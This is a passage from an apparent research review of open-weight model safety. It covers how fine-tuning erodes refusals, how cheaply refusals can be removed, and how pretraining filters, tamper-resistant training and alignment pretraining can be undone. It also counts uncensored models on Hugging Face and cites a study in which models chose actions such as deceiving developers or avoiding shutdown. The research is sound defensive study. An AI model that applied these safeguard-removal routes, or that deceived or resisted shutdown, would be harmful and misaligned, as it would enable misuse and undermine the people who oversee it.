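Fine-tuning on general requests weakened refusals in nearly every case, while fine-tuning on medical exam questions barely changed them. School mathematics hardly affected the corporate models, but it raised the compliance of OLMo 2, the only community-built model in the study, from 1% to between 24% and 36%. The reason is unclear. A developer who fine-tunes OLMo can't rely on safety results from Llama or Qwen, even for the same training data.

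The OLMo figures may also be too low for developers who train all the weights. Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of only two models, both corporate, and this weakened refusals more than LoRA did. After training on general or programming data, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 53.5% to 84.4% of the harmful requests. But the judges read only the beginning of each answer and counted partial help as compliance, so some of the answers they counted would have been of little use.

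*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on the same school mathematics problems that did no harm in Cao and colleagues' runs. Developers therefore cannot predict the outcome from the type of data alone and have to test the finished model.

A single test can also mislead. In the table, three runs of Qwen3 14B on the same programming data ended between 10.1% and 35.8%. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a smaller spread in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which fulfilled either 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending on the random seed. This model was much less harmful after training on its own answers to the same harmless questions than after training on other people's answers, which suggests that unfamiliar content or style does more damage than the mechanics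 of fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues call their models instruction-tuned, but the files they link to are base models, so their results are better evidence of random variation than of the loss of refusals.

There is less evidence on compression, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found more safety failures at two bits per weight than at four or eight. They compressed their own models to four bits before training them. The model trained on its own answers stayed close to its original level of harm, so this compression was probably not the main cause of the damage.

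### Why refusals are fragile

Refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* using base models, which had no refusal training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows an apology, so refusal training only had to teach them to start with an apology.

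The same researchers compared these base models with the companies' finished assistants, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The probabilities the two kinds of model assigned differed most for the first few tokens and much less after that. Refusal training has little effect on later tokens because a model that reliably begins with an apology almost never produces the rest of a harmful answer, so there is little to penalise. Fine-tuning on ordinary data then trains the model to begin by answering, which can undo the habit of apologising first.

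The missing opening words explain much of the loss of safety, but not all of it. When Guo and colleagues put the apology back at the start of responses from their damaged Llama models, without changing any weights, the attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most refusal training, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with much less.

Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the model. To measure this, Guo and colleagues calculated how strongly the probability of a refusal reacts to small changes in the weights. For each of *N* harmful requests, let *gᵢ* be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is a list of how much that number changes when each weight changes slightly. They then formed the matrix

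F = (1/N) · Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

for each block of weights. The eigenvalues of F give the sensitivity along different directions, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. Of the total sensitivity over the 64 strongest directions, the single strongest accounted for 49% in the case of refusals and 27% in the case of answers to science questions. A small change that happens to lie along one of these few directions can therefore do a lot of damage to refusals and little to the model's other abilities.

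In a further test, the researchers copied the activity of the safe model's last layer into the fine-tuned version. This restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal words over compliant ones. The result is limited evidence for the idea, because the last layer determines the next word almost directly, so copying its activity largely copies the safe model's choice of word. Deliberately removing refusals provides better evidence, since suppressing one pattern of internal activity is enough to make a model comply.

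Cao and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by each original model's internal activity, then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions differed from the originals only just before the answer begins, where the distance between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

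These models evidently still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but it had less effect on how they began their answers. This fits with the importance of the first words. It fits less well with *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The two views are compatible if the model forgets only the habit of refusing. However, the probes detect what information is present, not whether the model uses it, and they worked less well on requests from sources they had not been trained on.

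### Deliberate removal and the safety gap

Fine-tuning can remove refusals very cheaply. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to raise GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than $0.20. The same training examples raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%.

What the person gains depends on how much the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They estimated a model's effective dangerous capability as

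D = A · C

where A is its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for weapons and hacking, and C is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is D without safeguards minus D with them.

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and left accuracy about the same. Refusal training had therefore suppressed the knowledge without deleting it. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, D would be about 0.52 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one. With safeguards, D was below 0.05 for most sizes, so tests of the released models would not have shown this difference.

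These numbers are useful for comparing models but do not measure the danger itself. A model that never refused and guessed every answer at random would score about 0.25. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. Some methods of removing refusals also made the models 10 to 30 percentage points worse at harmless trivia, but another had almost no effect on the quality of their answers.

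Dombrowski and colleagues tested no community-built models, but the same mechanism probably applies to them, because builders such as Ai2 and the Apertus team use similar refusal training. The larger Apertus 1.5 model scored about as well as Llama 3.3 70B on WMDP, so its refusals probably hide a similar amount of capability. This hidden capability should matter more in large community-built models such as K2 Horizon, which is another reason to test copies without refusals before release, as Xu and colleagues did.

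*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), from an international expert panel, similarly concludes that technical measures for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". It cites research that used fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples to reverse unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge after a model has acquired it. It describes filtering that knowledge out before pretraining as more promising.

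### What a well-meaning developer can do

An ordinary developer has an easier problem, because no one is trying to defeat the safeguard. The simplest remedy is to add some refusals to the training. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly stayed the same or improved slightly, though one model's score on one test fell by 10.6 points.

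Those tests measured knowledge and reading, so they would not have revealed needless refusals. A developer who adds only refusals could make the model as overcautious as Apertus 1.5, so the added examples should include some requests that sound alarming but are harmless, paired with helpful answers. *AsFT* (2025) reports that mixing in safety examples works only within a narrow range of learning rates, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. The paper proposes a competing remedy, so its researchers had some interest in finding this weakness.

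Developers who fine-tune fully open models have an advantage here. Ai2 published the safety data it used for OLMo, so anyone who fine-tunes OLMo can mix in some of the original examples. Those who fine-tune Llama have to find or write substitutes. Published data might also help developers judge the risk beforehand. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that refusals last longer when the original safety data are less similar to the fine-tuning data. Developers can check this similarity only if the safety data have been released, but releasing them could also help someone choose the fine-tuning data that do the most damage.

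Another approach is to limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. LoRA does this to some extent, and many developers already use it to save money. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples produced an attack success rate of 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples the rates were 44.8% and 71.2%, so the protection weakened with more data. LoRA also preserved general knowledge far better. But all the losses in the table above occurred with LoRA, so it is not enough by itself.

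Qi, Panda and colleagues placed the limit where they thought refusals were most vulnerable, on the first five tokens of the answer. Their method multiplies the usual training signal for each token by a weight

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability before fine-tuning. At the start, r is 1 and w is 1, so training proceeds normally. As a token becomes more likely than before, w falls and the training pushes it less. The constant β controls how quickly this happens. The researchers set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times as likely as before, w is about 0.02 if it is the third token of the answer and 0.89 if it is the thirtieth. The model can therefore learn new content quite freely but can hardly change how it begins.

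On Llama 2 7B, this worked well for harmless tasks:

| Task | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, limited training | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, limited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The original model's rate was 1.5%. The method reduced task performance only slightly except in mathematics, where accuracy fell by about four points while safety improved by little more than one. Gemma 7B lost almost no safety when trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way, so its developers would have gained almost nothing from the method. Before adopting it, developers should check whether ordinary training makes their model less safe.

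Some remedies can be applied after a model has been fine-tuned. *SafeGene* (2026) uses a small, reusable set of extra weights that carries safety behaviour from one model to another. Across five model families, fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the add-on lowered it to 28.4%, while accuracy on the developers' tasks stayed at about 90%. The final rate is still high, mainly because the models were easy to attack before fine-tuning.

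Model merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) merged Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each with its own fine-tuned version. Harmful answers became less frequent in most categories, and performance on the new task often improved. This is attractive for small projects because it requires no safety data or further training. The result applies to merging a model with its own safe original, and may not hold when hobbyists merge several models with different safety training.

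Developers can also try to remove the training examples that make a model less safe. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces losses of safety to particular examples and tests the resulting filtered dataset on four models, including OLMo 2 1B. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that filtering alone has limits. When they chose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, Llama's attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for randomly chosen examples.

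The most practical approach for a small team is probably to fine-tune with LoRA, include a few dozen safety examples, some of them harmless requests that sound alarming, and test before and after training for both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals. This takes little computing time. The larger obstacle is that a developer building a mathematics tutor, for example, may have no reason to suspect that its refusals have changed.

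### How often ordinary users lose safety

Refusals weakened by at least ten percentage points in 84 (61%) of Cao and colleagues' 138 fine-tuned versions. That share depends on the models and datasets the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens to real developers. Three of the five datasets were general or programming instructions, which weakened refusals the most. The share would have been lower with more medical exam questions.

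Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published, which is closer to real use. They selected a few well-documented models from about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models. Eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's assistant. One of the eight was Meta's own base model, which never had the refusal training. Excluding that model, the other seven lost an average of 3.1 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 14.2 to a gain of 6.2. The Qwen derivatives showed no average loss.

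Even these modest figures are hard to interpret. The selection included copies whose makers had weakened their safety on purpose, and those copies are not evidence about accidental weakening. One copy whose refusals had been deliberately removed lost only 1.9 points, less than a copy adapted to call outside software, so the score is not a sensitive measure of refusals. Han and Takahashi also tested a patch that strengthens refusals without retraining. It raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points with little increase in needless refusals, but in the Qwen group the safety gains came with larger losses in helpfulness and general ability.

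A better estimate would need a random sample of the published derivatives of one model, such as OLMo or Apertus, with the deliberately uncensored ones counted separately. That sample would still miss the versions that companies and universities keep private. It also wouldn't show how much harm follows, because that depends on who uses the model. A fine-tuned copy that sorts invoices may never receive a dangerous request, but a public chatbot built from the same weights will probably receive some in its first week.

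## Experiments on pretraining data and tamper resistance: safety built in earlier

Fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply because the model still has the knowledge it was trained not to share. If a builder leaves a subject out of the pretraining text, an attacker has to find material on that subject and teach it to the model. In experiments with dangerous biology, this filtering held up far longer under fine-tuning than safeguards added after pretraining. Someone with suitable text can still undo it for less than $100 in computing time, and it does little to prevent behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as abuse.

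### Removing biology from the training text

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the main experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design as EleutherAI's Pythia and varied how strictly they filtered the text. Training used 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens in a final phase with more science and instructions.

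The team did not work with real weapons instructions. It targeted published research on subjects such as virus engineering, which is close to what a bioweapon maker would need but fairly harmless in itself. The makers of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, had already collected 24,453 such papers. The filter worked in four steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, listed technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.
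2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the final phase contained at least two terms and went on to the next step.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored each flagged document in chunks. The team removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The team filled the gaps with other text, so that every model had the same amount of training.

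In the strictest version, the team removed everything the word search had flagged, skipping the classifier that would have kept some of the material flagged by mistake. On labelled test documents, the search found 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it flagged was target material.

Building and running the full filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. About half of the filter's operations were used to generate examples for the classifier. A builder has to generate these only once, so the filter should add a smaller percentage to the training of a larger model.

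The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two versions of the biology test and on general tests. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology versions.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each answer rated separately | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word search only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
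| Word search, with the classifier in the final phase only | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word search and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept between half and three-fifths of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, and three other models all answered the same 405 correctly when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues left those 405 out of their multiple-choice test. The full WMDP test includes them, so scores on it, including those of Apertus 1.5, probably overstate what the models know.

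The average scores on general tests hardly changed, but they would not show every loss of ability. A published sample of the blocked terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", and the strictest version of the filter removed any page with at least two blocked terms. A model trained on data filtered this way could be noticeably less useful to a nurse or a biology student and still score just as well on tests of common sense.

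The models in the experiment also had little of the targeted knowledge even without filtering. The unfiltered model scored 43.0% on multiple choice, compared with 58.3% for OLMo 2 7B and 61.4% for Tülu 3 8B. These results don't show how much knowledge would remain after filtering in a model trained for ten times as long.

### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that trains a small set of added weights to scramble the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects and preserve it on everything else. On the biology tests alone, the two approaches did about equally well.

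The team then attacked the models by training them on the WMDP papers, the same kind of material that the filter had removed. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The longest attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the paper claims resistance up to about that length. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards.

The headline figures give the length of the attack, not the point at which a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat them as the most that full recovery takes, which goes slightly beyond the original wording. They estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing, assuming that all four runs together took the reported 17 hours on two processors.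 If each run took that long, the cost would be about $170, which is still trivial for anyone with a serious purpose.

The clearest result came from a harmless version of the attack, in which the team trained the models for just as long on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. General encyclopaedia articles are very unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken model advanced virology, so the knowledge must already have been in its weights, and the training only made it accessible again. The filtered models had much less of this knowledge to recover. For a hobbyist who adapts a model to a new task without thinking about weapons, filtering is therefore a far safer default than suppression.

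Anyone who wants to restore missing knowledge to a model needs text that contains it, and that text may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and they expect a really dangerous collection to require tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. This is plausible for weapons work that few people understand, but the obstacle is weaker where the text is public. The team kept the documents it removed private, but the web text it started from and the filtering code are available. That openness makes the filter easier to check, but it also means someone could probably reconstruct much of the removed set and use it to reverse the filtering.

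Filtering can also be circumvented without further training, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could therefore use information that its builder had removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for the information gains little from the model. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a set of papers that a beginner could find but not understand.

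Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then put the information in the prompt.

The team also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with wrong details, then mixed the altered papers into the final phase of training. The models often scored higher on the biology tests afterwards. One likely reason is that the false papers taught them enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

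### Finer filters and active suppression

Three groups extended this work in 2026, all with smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because small models know too little about weapons for a test to detect a difference. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers replaced each with a blank that the model never had to predict. A news story could stay in the training text with only its medical sentence blanked out.

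They measured the effect of filtering by how much computing time it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computing time to match token filtering, and about 1/30 to match document filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

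Their fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's internal activity on a subject towards a random pattern. Restoring a document-filtered model took only 1.5 times as many tokens as restoring a model treated with RMU, while restoring a model trained with blanked-out tokens took 13 times as many as RMU.

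At EPFL, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents. In its simplest form, that step changes the weights θ to

θ + c · η · ∇ℓ(θ)

where ℓ is the usual pretraining loss on the medical text, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength. Ordinary training subtracts such a term to predict text better. Adding it makes the model predict medical text worse.

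The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted held-out papers as well as an unfiltered model. For the largest size, about one billion parameters, they report these amounts:

| Method | Tokens needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
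| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion, and general prediction barely worsened. Performance on biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, was somewhat worse than with filtering alone.

Despite the factor of 20, 2.09 million tokens is only a few hundred research papers, or about 0.01% of the model's pretraining, and far less than the 305 million tokens in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues. Differences between the tests explain much of this gap. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its style and common vocabulary, whereas answering quiz questions requires particular facts. Even after the suppressed model had caught up on prediction, it still did worse than the filtered one on medical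 questions. Token counts from different papers are therefore not comparable, although ratios within one of these papers are informative.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that predict protein sequences. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and some already leave out viruses as a precaution. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at viral proteins but left them about as good at others, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

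An attacker can get the missing sequences from a public database, so the argument that good training text is expensive clearly doesn't apply here, though it does apply to some other dangerous subjects.

These studies also have conflicting results on the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that the share of pretraining needed to undo a filter falls as models grow, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rises. Some of the difference may be because only Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text. Until someone runs the experiment on a bigger model, a builder on the scale of K2 Horizon has no good basis for predicting how much training it would take to undo a filter.

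### Rehearsing the attack

Filtering is no help to a builder who starts from someone else's weights, as Ai2 did with the largest Tülu. Tamper-resistant training is meant for finished models. The best-known version is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. The method makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much dangerous ability the copy has regained. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time. In outline, training looks for weights θ that minimise

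K(θ) + λ · average over attacks *a* of B(*a*(θ))

K is the loss on ordinary tasks, *a*(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack *a*, and B is low when the attacked model still cannot help. The constant λ sets how much ordinary ability the builder will give up for resistance.

The average in the formula covers only the attacks that the builder simulated, but a real attacker can choose other data, another learning rate or a longer training run. Each simulated attack also takes computing time, so the simulations have to be short.

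Tamirisa and colleagues reported that safeguards built with their method, TAR, survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, who compiled the attack lengths in earlier work, list 500 steps as the longest attack in the TAR paper. They also report that two other groups found the method much less durable. Che and colleagues used attacks of no more than 16 steps, while Qi and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 but often needed fewer. Both groups also found that TAR damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities, which would put off most builders even if the protection held.

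O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate. They tested a related method that combines circuit breaking with simulated attacks on the model's internal activity, and it performed about the same as circuit breaking alone. There is therefore no direct comparison of TAR with filtering, though the re-tests make it unlikely that TAR would outperform filtering.

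The early claims for TAR are also a reason to be cautious about filtering. TAR's developers tested it against the attacks they could think of, and outsiders soon found better ones. O'Brien and colleagues say that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist, but they ran longer attacks than any earlier work in their comparison and released their models so that others can attack them too.

### Safety filters and legal filters

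The filters that community projects routinely use have other purposes. For Apertus 1.0, the Swiss team removed personal information, used only permissively licensed sources and respected websites' machine-readable requests not to be crawled, as Xu and colleagues explain. It applied these opt-outs retroactively, so it also removed sites that objected later from older collections. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also describe a filter for toxic text. For Dolma, the dataset behind Ai2's first OLMo models, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) removed text that classifiers rated as hateful or obscene and masked details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

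The Apertus team also changed the training objective itself to stop the model from reciting its sources. It used the Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens when it calculates the error:

L = − ( Σ mᵢ · log pᵢ ) / ( Σ mᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th token of a passage, and mᵢ is 0 for the small share of tokens that training skips and 1 for the rest. The model can see the skipped tokens when it predicts later ones, but it never learns to produce them there. A fixed calculation on the preceding tokens determines whether a token is skipped. If an article appears on a hundred websites, training skips the same words in every copy, so the model cannot learn them from another copy.

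Suppose training skips one token in 50 and the model can guess a skipped token half the time. A passage of 500 tokens has ten gaps, so the chance of reproducing it exactly is at most 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The model can still learn the passage's facts from the other 98% of the tokens and from other texts that word them differently.

To sort these measures into safety and law, it helps to ask who is harmed if one of them fails.

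| Measure | Who is harmed if it fails | Effect on dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs and licence rules | Website owners and authors | Accidental, if a removed site covered the subject |
| Loss against memorising | Authors, and people whose details appear in many copies of a text | Little, because facts remain |
| Removal of personal data | The people concerned, for example someone hiding from a stalker | None |
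| Toxicity filter | Users and the groups that the text insults | Little |
| Biology filter | Possible victims of an attack | Large for the subjects it covers |

Opt-outs and licence rules are important legal and ethical commitments to the people who wrote the text, but a model trained in compliance with all of them can still explain how to make a poison. Removing personal data is both a legal duty in much of the world and a safety measure. The Goldfish loss mainly serves copyright and privacy. A project that advertises "compliant" or "responsibly sourced" data therefore gives users no information about misuse, and none of the Apertus and OLMo measures described here targets weapons knowledge.

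### When toxic text helps

Evidence for the toxicity filter, which looks like the most obvious safety measure in the table, is mixed. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues (both 2025) trained models on text without toxic or other harmful content, then gave them safety training. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary, these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. The proposed explanation is that a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise it and learn to avoid it.

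O'Brien and colleagues checked this with two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on filtered data. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers for it to imitate.

These experiments suggest that filtering pretraining data can keep a model from learning specific knowledge but not from acquiring tendencies. The details of a virus experiment appear in few documents, so removing those documents removes the details. An insult needs only common words and a hostile attitude, which a model can pick up from a handful of examples. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering seems to work better against help with weapons than against offensive text. The explanation is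 plausible, but the direct test used only one pair of small models.

Missing knowledge could also make refusals harder to teach, since a model might fail to identify a dangerous question about a subject missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with blanked-out medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in needless refusals. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

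The researchers think the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. That is enough when a whole subject is off limits, but it would not help a model tell a dangerous virology question from a harmless one. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing two fields within medicine. A builder who filters whole documents, as most do, should then test whether the model refuses ordinary questions.

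### Teaching good behaviour during pretraining

If models need to know about harmful behaviour, a builder can keep text about it and add context. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They had a Llama model rewrite harmful passages to explain the danger, and turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals. For some models, they also scattered a special marker through harmful text. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through, and used only safe text before that. They trained one further model entirely on safe text.

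The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model, which agrees with the findings on toxicity. After all the models had the same post-training and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics, the safest under ordinary text generation was the one trained on the safety material from the 20% point of pretraining onwards. Its safety training therefore survived fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals. The experiment did not include fine-tuning on harmful answers, so it provides little evidence about resistance to a deliberate attack. An earlier start also meant more safety text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, although more text did not always produce a safer model.

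The marker allows an extra safeguard when the model runs. The software generates several continuations at once and drops those in which the marker is likely to come next. This worked best when the markers had been in the training data from the start. For open weights, it has the same flaw as a guard model, since anyone running a copy can generate text without this step.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models imitate what they read about AI. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, using the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as the baseline, and gave them 4,174 imagined situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text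 lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the text, lowered it to 9%.

The team had generated those documents from the same situations as the questions, so some of the improvement came from training on the situations being tested. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the team had generated no documents. A more serious objection is that choosing the better of two written options is easy. A model may have learned what a good AI is supposed to say without becoming any less likely to deceive someone during a long task. Models of this size can't do long tasks well enough to test this.

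The effect persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues post-trained the models with the example answers and preference tuning that Ai2 had used for Olmo 3, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. Ai2's safety data mostly concerns harmful requests from users and includes little about deception or power-seeking, so post-training was unlikely to close the gap. Training on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and programming data left the rates about the same.

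Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. Small projects could therefore afford this method, because they could apply it to an existing base model. It lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

Another result supports keeping some bad examples in the training data. A model trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly chose the misaligned action 51% of the time before post-training, which was more often than the baseline, but it did so less often than the baseline after post-training. Tice and colleagues think post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when the model has already seen clear examples of it.

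None of this protected the models against narrow harmful fine-tuning. The team trained all four on subtly bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model began to give extreme answers on unrelated subjects, and the added documents made no consistent difference. Bad advice contains no rare facts for a filter to remove, so the attacker needed only bad answers for the model to imitate.

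## Counts from model hubs: modified copies and their spread

Experiments show that people who have a model's weights can remove its refusals. To find out how often people do this, researchers have counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face. They found thousands, most of them compressed copies of models that someone else had modified. The original models came mostly from companies, probably because more people use those.

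### What 10a Labs counted

The latest count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The security firm searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts already known for uncensored models. It found 17,727 repositories, the pages where an account stores the files of a model or dataset. It then sorted them using OpenAI's GPT-5, which rejected 30.3% as false hits.

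That left 12,360 repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets. An original is a model whose publisher removed the refusals. A compressed copy holds the same modified weights in a smaller format.

Each original therefore had about 2.4 copies on average, but some models had far more than others. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

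Producing the originals has become easier. Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how models work internally. Then a programmer released a tool that does it with a single command. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and in early 2026 more than half of them were made with this tool.

The originals and the copies mostly come from different people. The study found at least 1,055 producers of originals, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model. It also found at least 1,011 accounts that made copies, but three of them made 52% of the copies. The largest takes requests from the public and made 36% of all copies. The owner of another claims to belong to the same team, so one group may have made about 40% of the copies.

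That second account looks more like a general conversion service than an effort to remove safeguards. It has converted more than 26,000 models. 10a Labs puts the uncensored share at 6%, but the 364 copies in the study would be only 1.4% of 26,000.

### Why deleting a page does not delete the model

A compressed copy is a complete set of files under another account, so it still works if the producer or Hugging Face deletes the original page. Copies also exist on private computers and on other sites, where Hugging Face cannot delete them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for 11,598 uncensored models from Hugging Face on five other hosting sites and found 3,826 (33%).

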